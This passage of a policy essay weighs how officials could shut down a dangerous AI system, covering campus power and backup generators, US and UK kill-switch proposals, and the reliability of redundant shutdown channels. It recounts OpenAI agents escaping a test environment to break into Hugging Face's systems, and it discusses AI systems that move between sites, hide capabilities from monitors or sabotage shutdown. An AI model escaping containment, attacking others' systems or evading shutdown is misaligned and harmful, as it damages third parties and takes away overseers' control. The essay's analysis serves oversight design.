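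The fuel may last longer than two days, because that estimate assumes the campus keeps running at full load. At 10 MW, the same 1.2 million liters would last 20 days. An agent serving customers may need far less than full power, while a large training run needs most of the campus. Cutting off supplies therefore works best against training, although two days would still be more than enough for a large cluster to exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

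Cutting the grid supply does have some value even if the data center can keep running for two days. Unlike an instant shutdown, the delay would let hospitals and banks move their services elsewhere before the power failed. It would also give the owner time to reconsider. However, the AI system would have the same two days, because the power that kept other customers' services running would keep it running too.

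Many real campuses fall between the first two rows because they generate some power on site but still depend heavily on the grid. At the Abilene campus, Crusoe's gas plant can carry at most a quarter of the first 1,200 MW. If the utility opened the breaker at full load, backup power would have to fill as much of the gap as it could. Each time a developer adds turbines to such a site, officials lose some of the control that cutting the grid supply gives them.

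### The cost to the grid

Utilities design their systems to survive the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they have less experience with the sudden loss of a large customer. In the Virginia events of July 2024 and July 2026, every 1,000 MW of lost demand raised the grid's frequency by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 Hz, assuming it was close to 60 Hz beforehand. Disconnecting a one-gigawatt campus there would be a smaller shock than either event, and operators could plan to reduce generation at the same moment.

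Disconnecting several campuses at once could endanger the grid. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, told the Wall Street Journal that the earlier losses had caused concern but no emergency, and asked what would happen at 3,000 or 5,000 MW (quoted in alchristie, *The Tail Wagging the Dog*). The July 2026 event exceeded 3,000 MW without causing a blackout. In Texas, disconnecting three one-gigawatt campuses together would remove more than the roughly 2,600 MW that the grid operator considers a dangerous loss.

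A dangerous system might be running at several sites, and officials would want to cut power to all of them at once. The grid would then take the full shock of losing that demand within seconds, but the shutdown would be complete only when the last site ran out of diesel. If operators disconnected the campuses one at a time, they would protect the grid but lose the element of surprise.

### When one site isn't enough

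A power cut stops only the machines that lose power. Axios reports that companies could turn off individual servers, but very strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Colgan and his co-authors consider only agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, but acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If a system can move faster than people can find it and order a shutdown, they write, "pulling the plug is unlikely to work".

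Cutting the power is more likely to stop a model that is still in training, because training needs a large share of a campus and the unfinished model exists in few places. Once a developer releases the model, copies run in many data centers, some abroad or owned by other companies, so a power cut at one site would do little. The best reason to care about grid independence is that a power cut is most useful early in a model's life, at the kind of campus that developers now want to supply with its own power.

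Each additional site where a system runs lowers the chance of stopping it everywhere. Suppose a system runs at five data centers and an order has a 90% chance of stopping any one of them in time. If the outcomes are independent, the order stops all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If one of the five has its own power and nobody can stop it by other means, the chance falls to zero. Shutting down the other four might still limit what the system could do, but it would not end the incident.

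Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing in resilience that limits what an AI system could attack. A power cut could help only with the first kind, and only while the system depends on sites that officials can identify. Once the system no longer depends on any one campus, grid independence makes little difference.

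In a preliminary RAND paper published in November 2025, Michael Vermeer considered three technical options that governments might use against an AI system that had already spread around the world. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which can damage electronics over a very wide area. The second is a global internet shutdown, and the third is the use of specialized AI tools against the rogue system. All three have severe limits and risks, and the first two would harm uninvolved people everywhere.

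Vermeer's three options don't include disconnecting data centers from the grid, which makes sense for a system that no longer depends on particular buildings. An internet shutdown would affect a campus with its own power plant as much as any other. The shutdown would cut the system off from the outside world but leave its chips running, so people would still have to go to the site and turn them off.

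### How people stopped the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face during evaluations of their hacking skills. The incident is the best recent evidence on how people respond to AI agents that break out of their limits. OpenAI describes it in a technical report, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave at a security conference.

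The first signs came long before the attack. By May 26, agents had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep them off it, and around that time an internal team noticed one agent doing so. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to an evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service that supplied software to the test machines. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed several weaknesses. The evaluations resumed on July 7.

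On July 8, agents escaped again by another route. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its service. About 700 agents took part directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Willison's timeline shows that the agents went from having access to one machine to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

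Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI, apparently without suspecting its own agents. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems on July 19 and began revoking credentials. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them after the attack. OpenAI realized only then that its own agents were responsible. It took its first containment measures that day and told the public on July 21.

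OpenAI contained its agents 23 days after the alert of June 27 and a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A shutdown switch could have helped during that time only if somebody had decided to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

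Neither OpenAI's summary of its response nor Willison's timeline includes any action involving electricity. People revoked credentials, took one service offline and closed security holes, which correspond to the second step of the Brown ladder. These measures were also narrower than a power cut, which could have interrupted every other job on the same servers. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or on the availability of its products.

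For most of the incident, neither company knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face, not even the one that owned them, so no official could have told a utility which building to disconnect. Colgan and his co-authors describe five ways they expect a shutdown order to fail, including difficulty locating the AI agent, backup power and legal uncertainty.

The incident is weaker evidence about worse cases. The agents were trying to solve the tasks in their evaluation, and OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure their abilities. OpenAI wanted to stop them once it understood what had happened. If an agent had resisted, or its owner had refused to stop it, officials might have had to consider a power cut. Part of the record depends on OpenAI's own account. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine only the events from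 July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review did not cover the decision of June 27 or the response after July 19.

### How much grid independence takes away

Grid independence currently takes away little of the ability to stop a dangerous AI system. For a grid cutoff to work, someone has to notice the danger, find the right site, and get a lawful order in time, and the system must stay at that site until the backup generators run out of diesel. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials would find the site in time in 70% of emergencies and get an order soon enough in 30% of those. Suppose also that, in half of the cases where they got an order, the system would still be confined to the site when the diesel ran out. Cutting the power would then work about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5), so grid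 independence could lower the chance of stopping the system by at most about 10 percentage points.

Losing the grid connection would matter much more if governments improved the other conditions for a successful shutdown. With a law that raised the chance of a timely order to 90%, a power cut would work about 32% of the time. That figure would rise further if the law also required the operator's generators to stop when the utility opened the breaker, because the system would have hours or minutes to move instead of two days. The law would not cover a campus that had opened without a grid connection before the change. The weakness of the present arrangements is therefore a poor reason to ignore grid independence.

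How much control officials lose when a campus is off the grid also depends on its fuel. If a gas-fired campus had two days of diesel, closing the pipeline valve would leave it with two days of power, the same as cutting the grid supply to an ordinary campus. Officials would first need legal authority over the pipeline company, which electricity law doesn't give them. At a campus that ran on a reactor or solar power, they would entirely lose the ability to stop it by cutting off its supply.

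If an owner refuses to stop the system, grid independence prevents officials from applying pressure by cutting the grid supply. That pressure is slow and would work best against a training run at a single campus. Without it, officials would have to get into the site and switch off the plant themselves. They would probably have to do the same at a grid-supplied campus if they could not wait two days.

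## Who should hold shutdown authority

Shutdown authority is the recognized right and practical ability of particular people to order and carry out an emergency shutdown. If officials had to enter an AI campus and switch off its power plant, for example, someone would first need the right to send them. The right and the ability often belong to different people. A cabinet secretary might have the right to stop a model without knowing which building it runs in, while a technician who could open the campus's main breaker in seconds might lose her job for doing so. Whoever holds the authority must be willing to use it when an AI system is dangerous, but not for any other purpose.

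### Developers, operators and utilities

The developer knows its system best and has the most precise tools. Its staff can revoke one agent's credentials or disable one capability, and quickly reverse a mistake. OpenAI's staff used such tools to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though only after the attack was over. But a developer has commercial reasons to delay a shutdown. It could also abuse the power by withdrawing a model, or threatening to, during a dispute with a government or a hospital group that relied on it. Contracts give customers little protection. An article on the legal website Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service, without liability for the customer's losses, if the law prohibits the service or it has become materially more expensive to provide.

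When a developer rents its computing, a separate company operates the data center. That operator can stop a model as easily at a campus with no grid connection as at one with a connection. But it can't see what a tenant's software is doing, so it would have to rely on someone else's report of an emergency. It might hesitate even in a real one, because the tenant could sue over a ruined training run if the report was wrong, and may also be the operator's only large customer. The operator could also abuse its position by threatening to cut off a tenant in a dispute over rent.

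Businesses that use AI agents may be even less prepared to stop them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Two members of Congress have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would let businesses and federal agencies see dangerous agents in their own networks and stop them, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill deals with small failures that an organization can contain by itself, and it would not help anyone stop a model at the campus where it runs.

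The argument for giving a utility shutdown authority is that it is independent of the developer. But a utility lacks expertise in AI and would need instructions from someone who has it. If it could decide for itself when to disconnect a campus, it might also threaten to do so in a dispute over prices, or give in to local politicians who disliked the campus. None of the bills and orders described below gives utilities any part in a shutdown. Grid independence therefore doesn't affect the arrangements lawmakers are now considering, but it would prevent them from relying on utilities later if they wanted to.

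### Governments and courts

A national government can combine intelligence from many sources, give orders to several companies at once, and answer to voters for the result. It has no commercial reason to keep a model running. However, it depends on the developer for most of its information about a model, and its officials may take days to agree on what the evidence means. It also has the most room to abuse shutdown authority. A president could use a shutdown order to punish a company that had criticized him, help a better-connected rival, or silence a service that carried embarrassing information.

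Courts are harder to capture. A judge is independent of both the company and the ministry, hears both sides and has to give reasons. The main problem is speed, because a large training run could pass a legal limit before both sides had found lawyers. A judge can issue an urgent order after hearing only one side, but this gives up much of what makes a court trustworthy. A judge also has no monitoring tools and would depend on experts, some of whom the developer would probably employ. Companies might also sue to interrupt a competitor. Courts are better suited to reviewing a shutdown after it has started, when a delay no longer leaves a dangerous system running.

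### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed American proposal. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, to issue rules within 90 days of enactment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The rules would cover AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. They would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from processing requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. They would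 also have to report each "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning of it.

Any of the following would count as a covered incident, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
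- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The secretary of homeland security could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. A complete shutdown is the most severe of several measures. When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow the system's responses, reduce its share of computing power, disable a single capability, or move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures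 could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency explains that the bill does not create a government shutdown button or give DHS direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check compliance through audits, operating data or on-site inspections.

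A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the higher fine may not deter the largest companies, because a full shutdown could cost a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI system over $20 million a day in revenue. DHS could also ask the attorney general to sue, but that would take time.

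The bill is weakest when the company's own controls don't work. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction is one of the grounds for an order, but the order would require the company to shut the system down, possibly with the controls that had just failed. On-site inspectors could confirm that the system was still running, but the bill gives them no authority to turn anything off. The bill also does not mention electricity, generators or the grid. A company that wanted to comply could reduce a model's computing power as easily in island mode as on grid power, so the campus's power supply would matter only when the company could not or would not obey. The Brown study's criticism that current proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown applies to this bill.

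The bill probably would not cover a model still in training either, because it applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earn revenue from it. It might also not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A breach that spreads from a test into another company's systems is arguably no longer part of the test, so the exemption might not apply. DHS or a court would have to settle the question, preferably before an emergency.

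By October 5 the bill had at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. As of November 26, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3.

### Other proposals in the United States and Britain

Louisiana Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that he would let the companies decide when to use it. This would prevent the government from misusing the switch for political purposes, but a company could still wait too long to use it. On September 16, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut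 that one senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, so the Senate has not rejected the bill on its merits. Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, focuses instead on how companies develop AI. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The power could therefore apply to a training run, where a shutdown is most likely to work. The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers, such as audits and incident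 reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but the text of that version had not appeared a week later.

That conflict matters in California, where many of the leading developers are based. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told state agencies to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models was feasible. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that officials also had to consider requiring companies to host independent auditors and report loss-of-control incidents. Newsom named outside experts to work on the order in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The order does not require companies to install anything, and the report was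 to recommend changes to state law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

The British proposal comes closest to covering the power supply. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, drafted it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with backing from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. It would let a government minister shut down an AI system or the data center that runs it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, a site could resume only after taking corrective measures and setting up monitoring.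 According to Mondaq, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology has been compromised and is likely to harm human life or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The minister would have to give as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it, and Mondaq still described it as a proposal after the American export-control order of June 2026.

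Unlike the American bills, the amendment puts duties on data center operators. An operator could obey a shutdown order with or without a grid connection, provided that the shutdown equipment also stopped the on-site generators. Press accounts of the amendment, the Emergency Button Act, the FRONTIER Act and the California order don't mention on-site power.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who carries it out | Would it reach a model in training? |
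|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Company that offers the model | Probably not |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Company | Company | Probably not, since it concerns models for sale |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Developer | Yes |
| California executive order | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| UK amendment | Government minister | Data-center operator | Yes, at a site in the UK |

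The European Union's AI Act already gives authorities the related power to order a company, in some circumstances, to withdraw access to a high-risk AI system. According to Mondaq, it is unclear how this power would work in practice, especially if a system ran outside the EU and caused harm inside it.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed the DATA Act, which would exempt large electricity users with their own separate power systems from regulation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The rationale is that a system with no connection to the grid can't cause a blackout for anyone else. Fisher (2026), who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics* that data centers should be able to protect themselves against a future president who tries to cut off their electricity. He is concerned about a backlash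 over household bills, but a site out of reach of such an order would also be out of reach of an order to shut down a dangerous AI system. The DATA Act would not shield a company from the AI Kill Switch Act, which amends homeland-security law and applies wherever the power comes from. But it would remove one set of rules that regulators might have used to require a campus to be able to turn off its own generators. The DATA Act was still only a proposal in February 2026.

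### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw its most advanced AI models without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. According to Mondaq, the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled access for everyone. The government feared that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

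The department used export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. British users lost access without warning. Mondaq notes that hosting a model in Britain would not have helped them, because a developer can shut down its service remotely. Mondaq's account, written the following month, gives no date for the return of access, so the total cost to customers is hard to judge.

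The order is good evidence that a government can quickly stop the public from using a model when the developer obeys. Officials did not have to find a data center, ask a utility for help or win a court case. The order would have worked just as well against a model running at a campus with its own gas plant, because the chips' location and power supply made no difference. The order also supports the idea behind the Kill Switch Act that going through the developer is the fastest way to stop a model.

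The order is much weaker evidence about loss of control. Anthropic could still operate its own systems and chose to comply, so the case does not show what would happen if an owner refused. The order concerned who could use the models and did not require the company to switch off any chips. Closing customer accounts would not have stopped a runaway system that no longer depended on them.

The order also cut off every American user, although officials wanted to exclude only foreigners, because the company could not apply the rule selectively. A better-designed order might have disabled the models' hacking abilities and left the rest available, as the graduated measures in the Kill Switch Act would allow. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the United States had shown enormous power over advanced AI without any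 coherent legal framework for using it. No law defined how much danger would justify such a shutdown.

### False alarms and dependent services

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for Lawfare, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would decide, but the act is much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified. An AI system escaping human control and a hospital scheduling program that ignores an instruction because of a fault could both be pursuing an unintended goal, and both might count as covered incidents. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown over a scheduling fault, but the secretary would be the first to judge proportionality.

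A mistaken order could stay in force for a week or more. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would remain in effect meanwhile. DHS would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no date on which an order expires.

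During that week, other people would lose services they rely on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing access to a model could disrupt business operations overnight, and that a switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Small companies are more exposed because many depend on the same few models. Senator Paul, similarly worried about an open-ended mandate, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions.

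Supporters can answer part of this. The Kill Switch Act's size thresholds would exempt most such software, although a prescription tool built on one of the largest models would stop if that model did. The bill provides for moving services to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the harm if the replacement worked well enough and did not share the fault. Mondaq recommends that customers use older models where they are adequate, because a government is less likely to shut them down, and keep manual procedures or another provider ready. After the June order, businesses need such plans whether or not Congress passes a kill-switch law.

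Barlet also expects clear rules to encourage companies to adopt AI, because he thinks uncertainty deters them more than regulation does. That is plausible, but he offers no data, and a rule with a vague trigger for shutdown would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

### Political misuse and attacks on the switch

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* sets out the case against giving the government shutdown authority, mostly through Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He thinks officials are very unlikely to use the power in time against a real intrusion and far more likely to misuse it. He is particularly concerned about free speech, because AI systems are a communications technology, and a government that can turn one off can control what people read and write. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power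 To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* says a federal judge found that a major government action against an AI company in 2026 was likely illegal retaliation under the First Amendment. The account is secondhand, but such a finding would show that the danger is not hypothetical.

The best argument for a shutdown law is that the government already has the power and uses it without rules. Mondaq reports that US technology companies want a law with an objective and transparent procedure, because export controls are open to political pressure. Unlike the June order, the Kill Switch Act would include a list of triggers, a duty to report to Congress and a right of appeal. But officials could still use export controls, so the Act would limit misuse only if they chose the new procedure or Congress barred the old one. The Act would also exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from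 freedom-of-information requests, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder for the public to judge whether an order was justified.

Reason also reports that Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies in 2010. Lawmakers abandoned it partly because central control could have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure. The single point of failure is a serious concern for an AI campus. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on its own power plant to survive an attack would gain little if a hostile government could stop its models with a false shutdown command, without damaging the grid, the pipeline or the campus.

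The Kill Switch Act reduces this risk because it has no central switch. An attacker would have to break into each company's controls separately or deceive its staff with a forged order, and staff can telephone the department to check an order. Companies already need shutdown controls for their own use, so the bill would create fewer new targets than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. The British amendment would create more because it requires equipment at each data center. That equipment's usefulness to an attacker would depend largely on whether it accepted remote commands or needed a person at the site.

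Thierer also objects that companies might do only what the law required and stop competing to be safer, and that American rules would not bind Chinese developers. He points to commercial drones, where years of American paperwork left the market to China. The comparison has limits, since the Kill Switch Act would not require companies to get official approval before releasing a model. The bill's definition of a covered company has no exception for foreign firms, but DHS could do little to make a developer in China obey. When Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, Kennedy refused because he thought another study could delay action further.

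### Dividing the authority

Relying on any one candidate is unsafe because each has weaknesses. Mike Litvinenko, chief executive of Eximion, told TechRound that laboratories need their own emergency stop but that the legal power should not belong to companies alone. His view is reasonable and fits the events of 2026, when OpenAI was slow to stop its own agents and the government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models without a standard to act on.

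A workable division would start with the developer's staff, who should be able to stop a system without asking anyone and without fear of losing their jobs. If they did not act, a named government official could order a shutdown under a published standard, which should also cover models in training and escapes from tests. If the company did not carry out the order within a fixed time, the data-center operator would be legally required to turn off the servers and the on-site generation. The law would have to protect the operator from lawsuits by its tenant for obeying. A court would review the order within days, and the order would lapse unless the judge renewed it. Somebody would also need the power to approve a restart, a need the British amendment addresses.

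None of the current proposals contains all of this. The largest gap is the duty on the operator, because it is the only part that would work at an off-grid campus if the developer refused to act. With that duty, the absence of a utility that could cut the power would matter much less, as long as the operator and developer were separate companies. If one company trained the models, ran the buildings and owned the power plant, orders to the developer and the operator would go to the same people. Officials would then need their own trained staff who could enter the site and shut it down, or a second party with physical control of part of the power supply.

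A shutdown should not require every party's agreement, since any one of them could then block it. Letting each party order a shutdown alone would make mistaken ones more likely, which is a reason to give that power to as few people as possible and to make the first measures easy to reverse.

A government's own campus needs separate treatment. If a federal agency trained a model for its own use at an Energy Department site, the Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, because the agency would have no customers and no revenue from the model. Any shutdown order would also have to come from the administration that ran the campus. An inspector who reported to Congress and could visit the site and take urgent cases to a judge would give someone outside the administration a way to object.

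## The engineering trade-off between failed and unwanted shutdowns

Shutdown equipment can go wrong in two opposite ways. In a failed shutdown, somebody orders the campus to stop and it keeps running. In an unwanted shutdown, the campus stops because of a fault, an attacker or an improper order. Safety writers mostly worry about failed shutdowns, while advocates of continuity of compute mostly worry about unwanted ones. Engineers who protect refineries and pipelines have dealt with both for decades, and they can calculate how much a change that makes one less likely raises the chance of the other.

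### Two valves on a pipeline

A refinery has safety equipment that works separately from its ordinary controls. Sensors measure something such as pressure, a small computer checks whether the reading is dangerous, and if it is, a valve closes or a breaker opens. Engineers call a shutdown without any danger a false trip or spurious trip. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses the example of a pipeline with two safety valves, one behind the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency stop fails only if both stick open, but the flow also stops if either closes by mistake. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, applies the same reasoning to any number of valves. Each extra valve makes a failed emergency stop less likely but false trips more frequent.

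False trips can make a plant less safe as well as less productive. Ye warns that operators who see too many of them lose trust in the equipment and may bypass it, and that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Some false trips are themselves dangerous, such as an airbag inflating while the car is moving. But IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, classes the faults behind false trips as "safe failures", because a stopped plant is normally a safe one. That assumption is reasonable for a campus that only trains models but not for one that runs software for hospitals.

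### Four arrangements compared

A channel here means one complete way of stopping a campus, such as a breaker with its own controls. Four quantities describe it: the rate λ of hidden failures, which nobody notices until a test or an emergency; the time T between tests; the rate s of false trips; and the time r staff need to repair a channel after a false trip. The formulas below are simplified ones from industrial practice and assume that the channels are identical, fail independently and are tested at the same time, and that λT is small.

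Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the chance of a failed shutdown by averaging over the time T between tests. If hidden failures occur in a channel at rate λ, the chance that it has failed unnoticed by time t after a test is about λt. This rises from zero to λT just before the next test, so the average is λT/2. If either of two channels can trigger a shutdown, it fails only when both have failed. That has a chance of (λt)² at time t, which averages (λT)²/3. If both channels must agree, one hidden failure is enough to block a shutdown, so the chance is λT, double that of a single channel. If two of three must agree, a shutdown fails when any two have failed. Each of the three possible pairs adds (λT)²/3, for a total of (λT)².

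The rates of false trips follow from similar reasoning. If one channel trips falsely s times a year, two channels that can each act alone cause 2s false shutdowns a year. If both must agree, a false trip in one channel causes a shutdown only if the other also trips within the repair time r. The chance of that is about sr, so the rate is 2s × sr, or 2s²r. With three channels, any two of which must agree, the first false trip occurs 3s times a year and a second can come from either of the other two channels, so the rate is 3s × 2sr, or 6s²r.

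Suppose each channel has a hidden failure once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and a false trip once in ten years (s = 0.1 a year), staff test it once a year (T = 1), and a repair takes eight hours (r = 8/8,760 of a year). The hidden-failure rate is close to one Lundteigen and Rausand use for an industrial component, but nobody has published such rates for an AI campus.

| Arrangement | Chance of a failed shutdown | Result | False trips a year | Result |
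|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 1% | s | One in 10 years |
| Either of two can act | (λT)²/3 | 0.013% | 2s | One in 5 years |
| Both of two must agree | λT | 2% | 2s²r | One in about 55,000 years |
| Two of three must agree | (λT)² | 0.04% | 6s²r | One in about 18,000 years |

Compared with using one channel, letting either of two channels trigger a shutdown makes failed shutdowns 75 times rarer but doubles the false trips. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates false trips but doubles the chance of a failed shutdown. Requiring two of three to agree keeps both failed shutdowns and false trips rare, because a dead channel can't block a shutdown that the other two trigger, and a channel that trips falsely can't cause one by itself. This design needs a third channel and prompt repairs. If repairs took a month, the false-trip rate would rise to one in 200 years.

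Repairs can also leave a campus unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a case with two channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown, and a month-long repair. If staff take both channels out of service while the plant keeps running, the repair adds 57 times as much risk of a failed shutdown as the hidden failures do. Stopping the plant during the repair would avoid this, but an AI company would be reluctant to do that in the middle of a training run.

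A utility that can disconnect a campus is in effect an extra shutdown channel. If staff and the utility can each stop the campus, it belongs in the second row of the table. Without a grid connection, it belongs in the first row, where failed shutdowns are 75 times as likely. The loss would be much smaller if power cuts worked as rarely as in the earlier invented example, where they stopped the system in only about 10% of emergencies. Losing that channel would raise the chance of a failed shutdown from 0.9% to 1%.

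The table also covers only equipment. A shutdown also needs someone to detect the danger and order the stop, and when the chances of human and equipment failure are small, they roughly add up. If people failed to order a shutdown in 10% of real emergencies, replacing a single channel with two-of-three would cut the total chance of failure only from 10.9% to 10.0%. The Hugging Face attack involved this kind of human failure, because people misjudged the warnings.

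### Failures that channels share

Channels that look separate often share a weakness, such as a faulty batch of parts, the same wrong setting or a room that can flood. Suppose 10% of hidden failures and 10% of false trips affect every channel at once. Engineers usually treat these shared failures as one extra component on which the whole system depends. This component adds 0.1 × λT/2, or 0.1%, to the chance of a failed shutdown, and 0.1 × s, or one false trip in 100 years, to the rate of false trips. Independent failures then occur at 90% of their original rate.

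| Arrangement | Failed shutdown, no shared failures | Failed shutdown, 10% shared | False trips, no shared failures | False trips, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | One in 10 years | One in 10 years |
| Either of two can act | 0.013% | 0.11% | One in 5 years | About one in 5 years |
| Both of two must agree | 2% | About 2% | One in about 55,000 years | One in 100 years |
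| Two of three must agree | 0.04% | 0.13% | One in about 18,000 years | One in 100 years |

With shared failures included, two-of-three is less than eight times better than one channel at preventing failed shutdowns, down from 25 times, and ten times better at preventing false trips, down from about 1,800 times. Adding a fourth channel of the same kind would achieve little, because shared failures alone keep the chance of a failed shutdown at 0.1% or more.

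A 10% share is realistic and may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and put the shared fraction at 12% for emergency shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers. An industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7%. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no shared failures and others had many, so an average is a poor estimate for any one site. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) also identifies shared hardware failures as the main concern in the redundant systems that shut down nuclear reactors.

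These calculations are still rough. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses nearly the same formulas, but the full versions in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also include failures that the equipment detects by itself. Ye notes that the shared fraction for false trips can differ from the one for hidden failures, since a jammed valve can't close by mistake.

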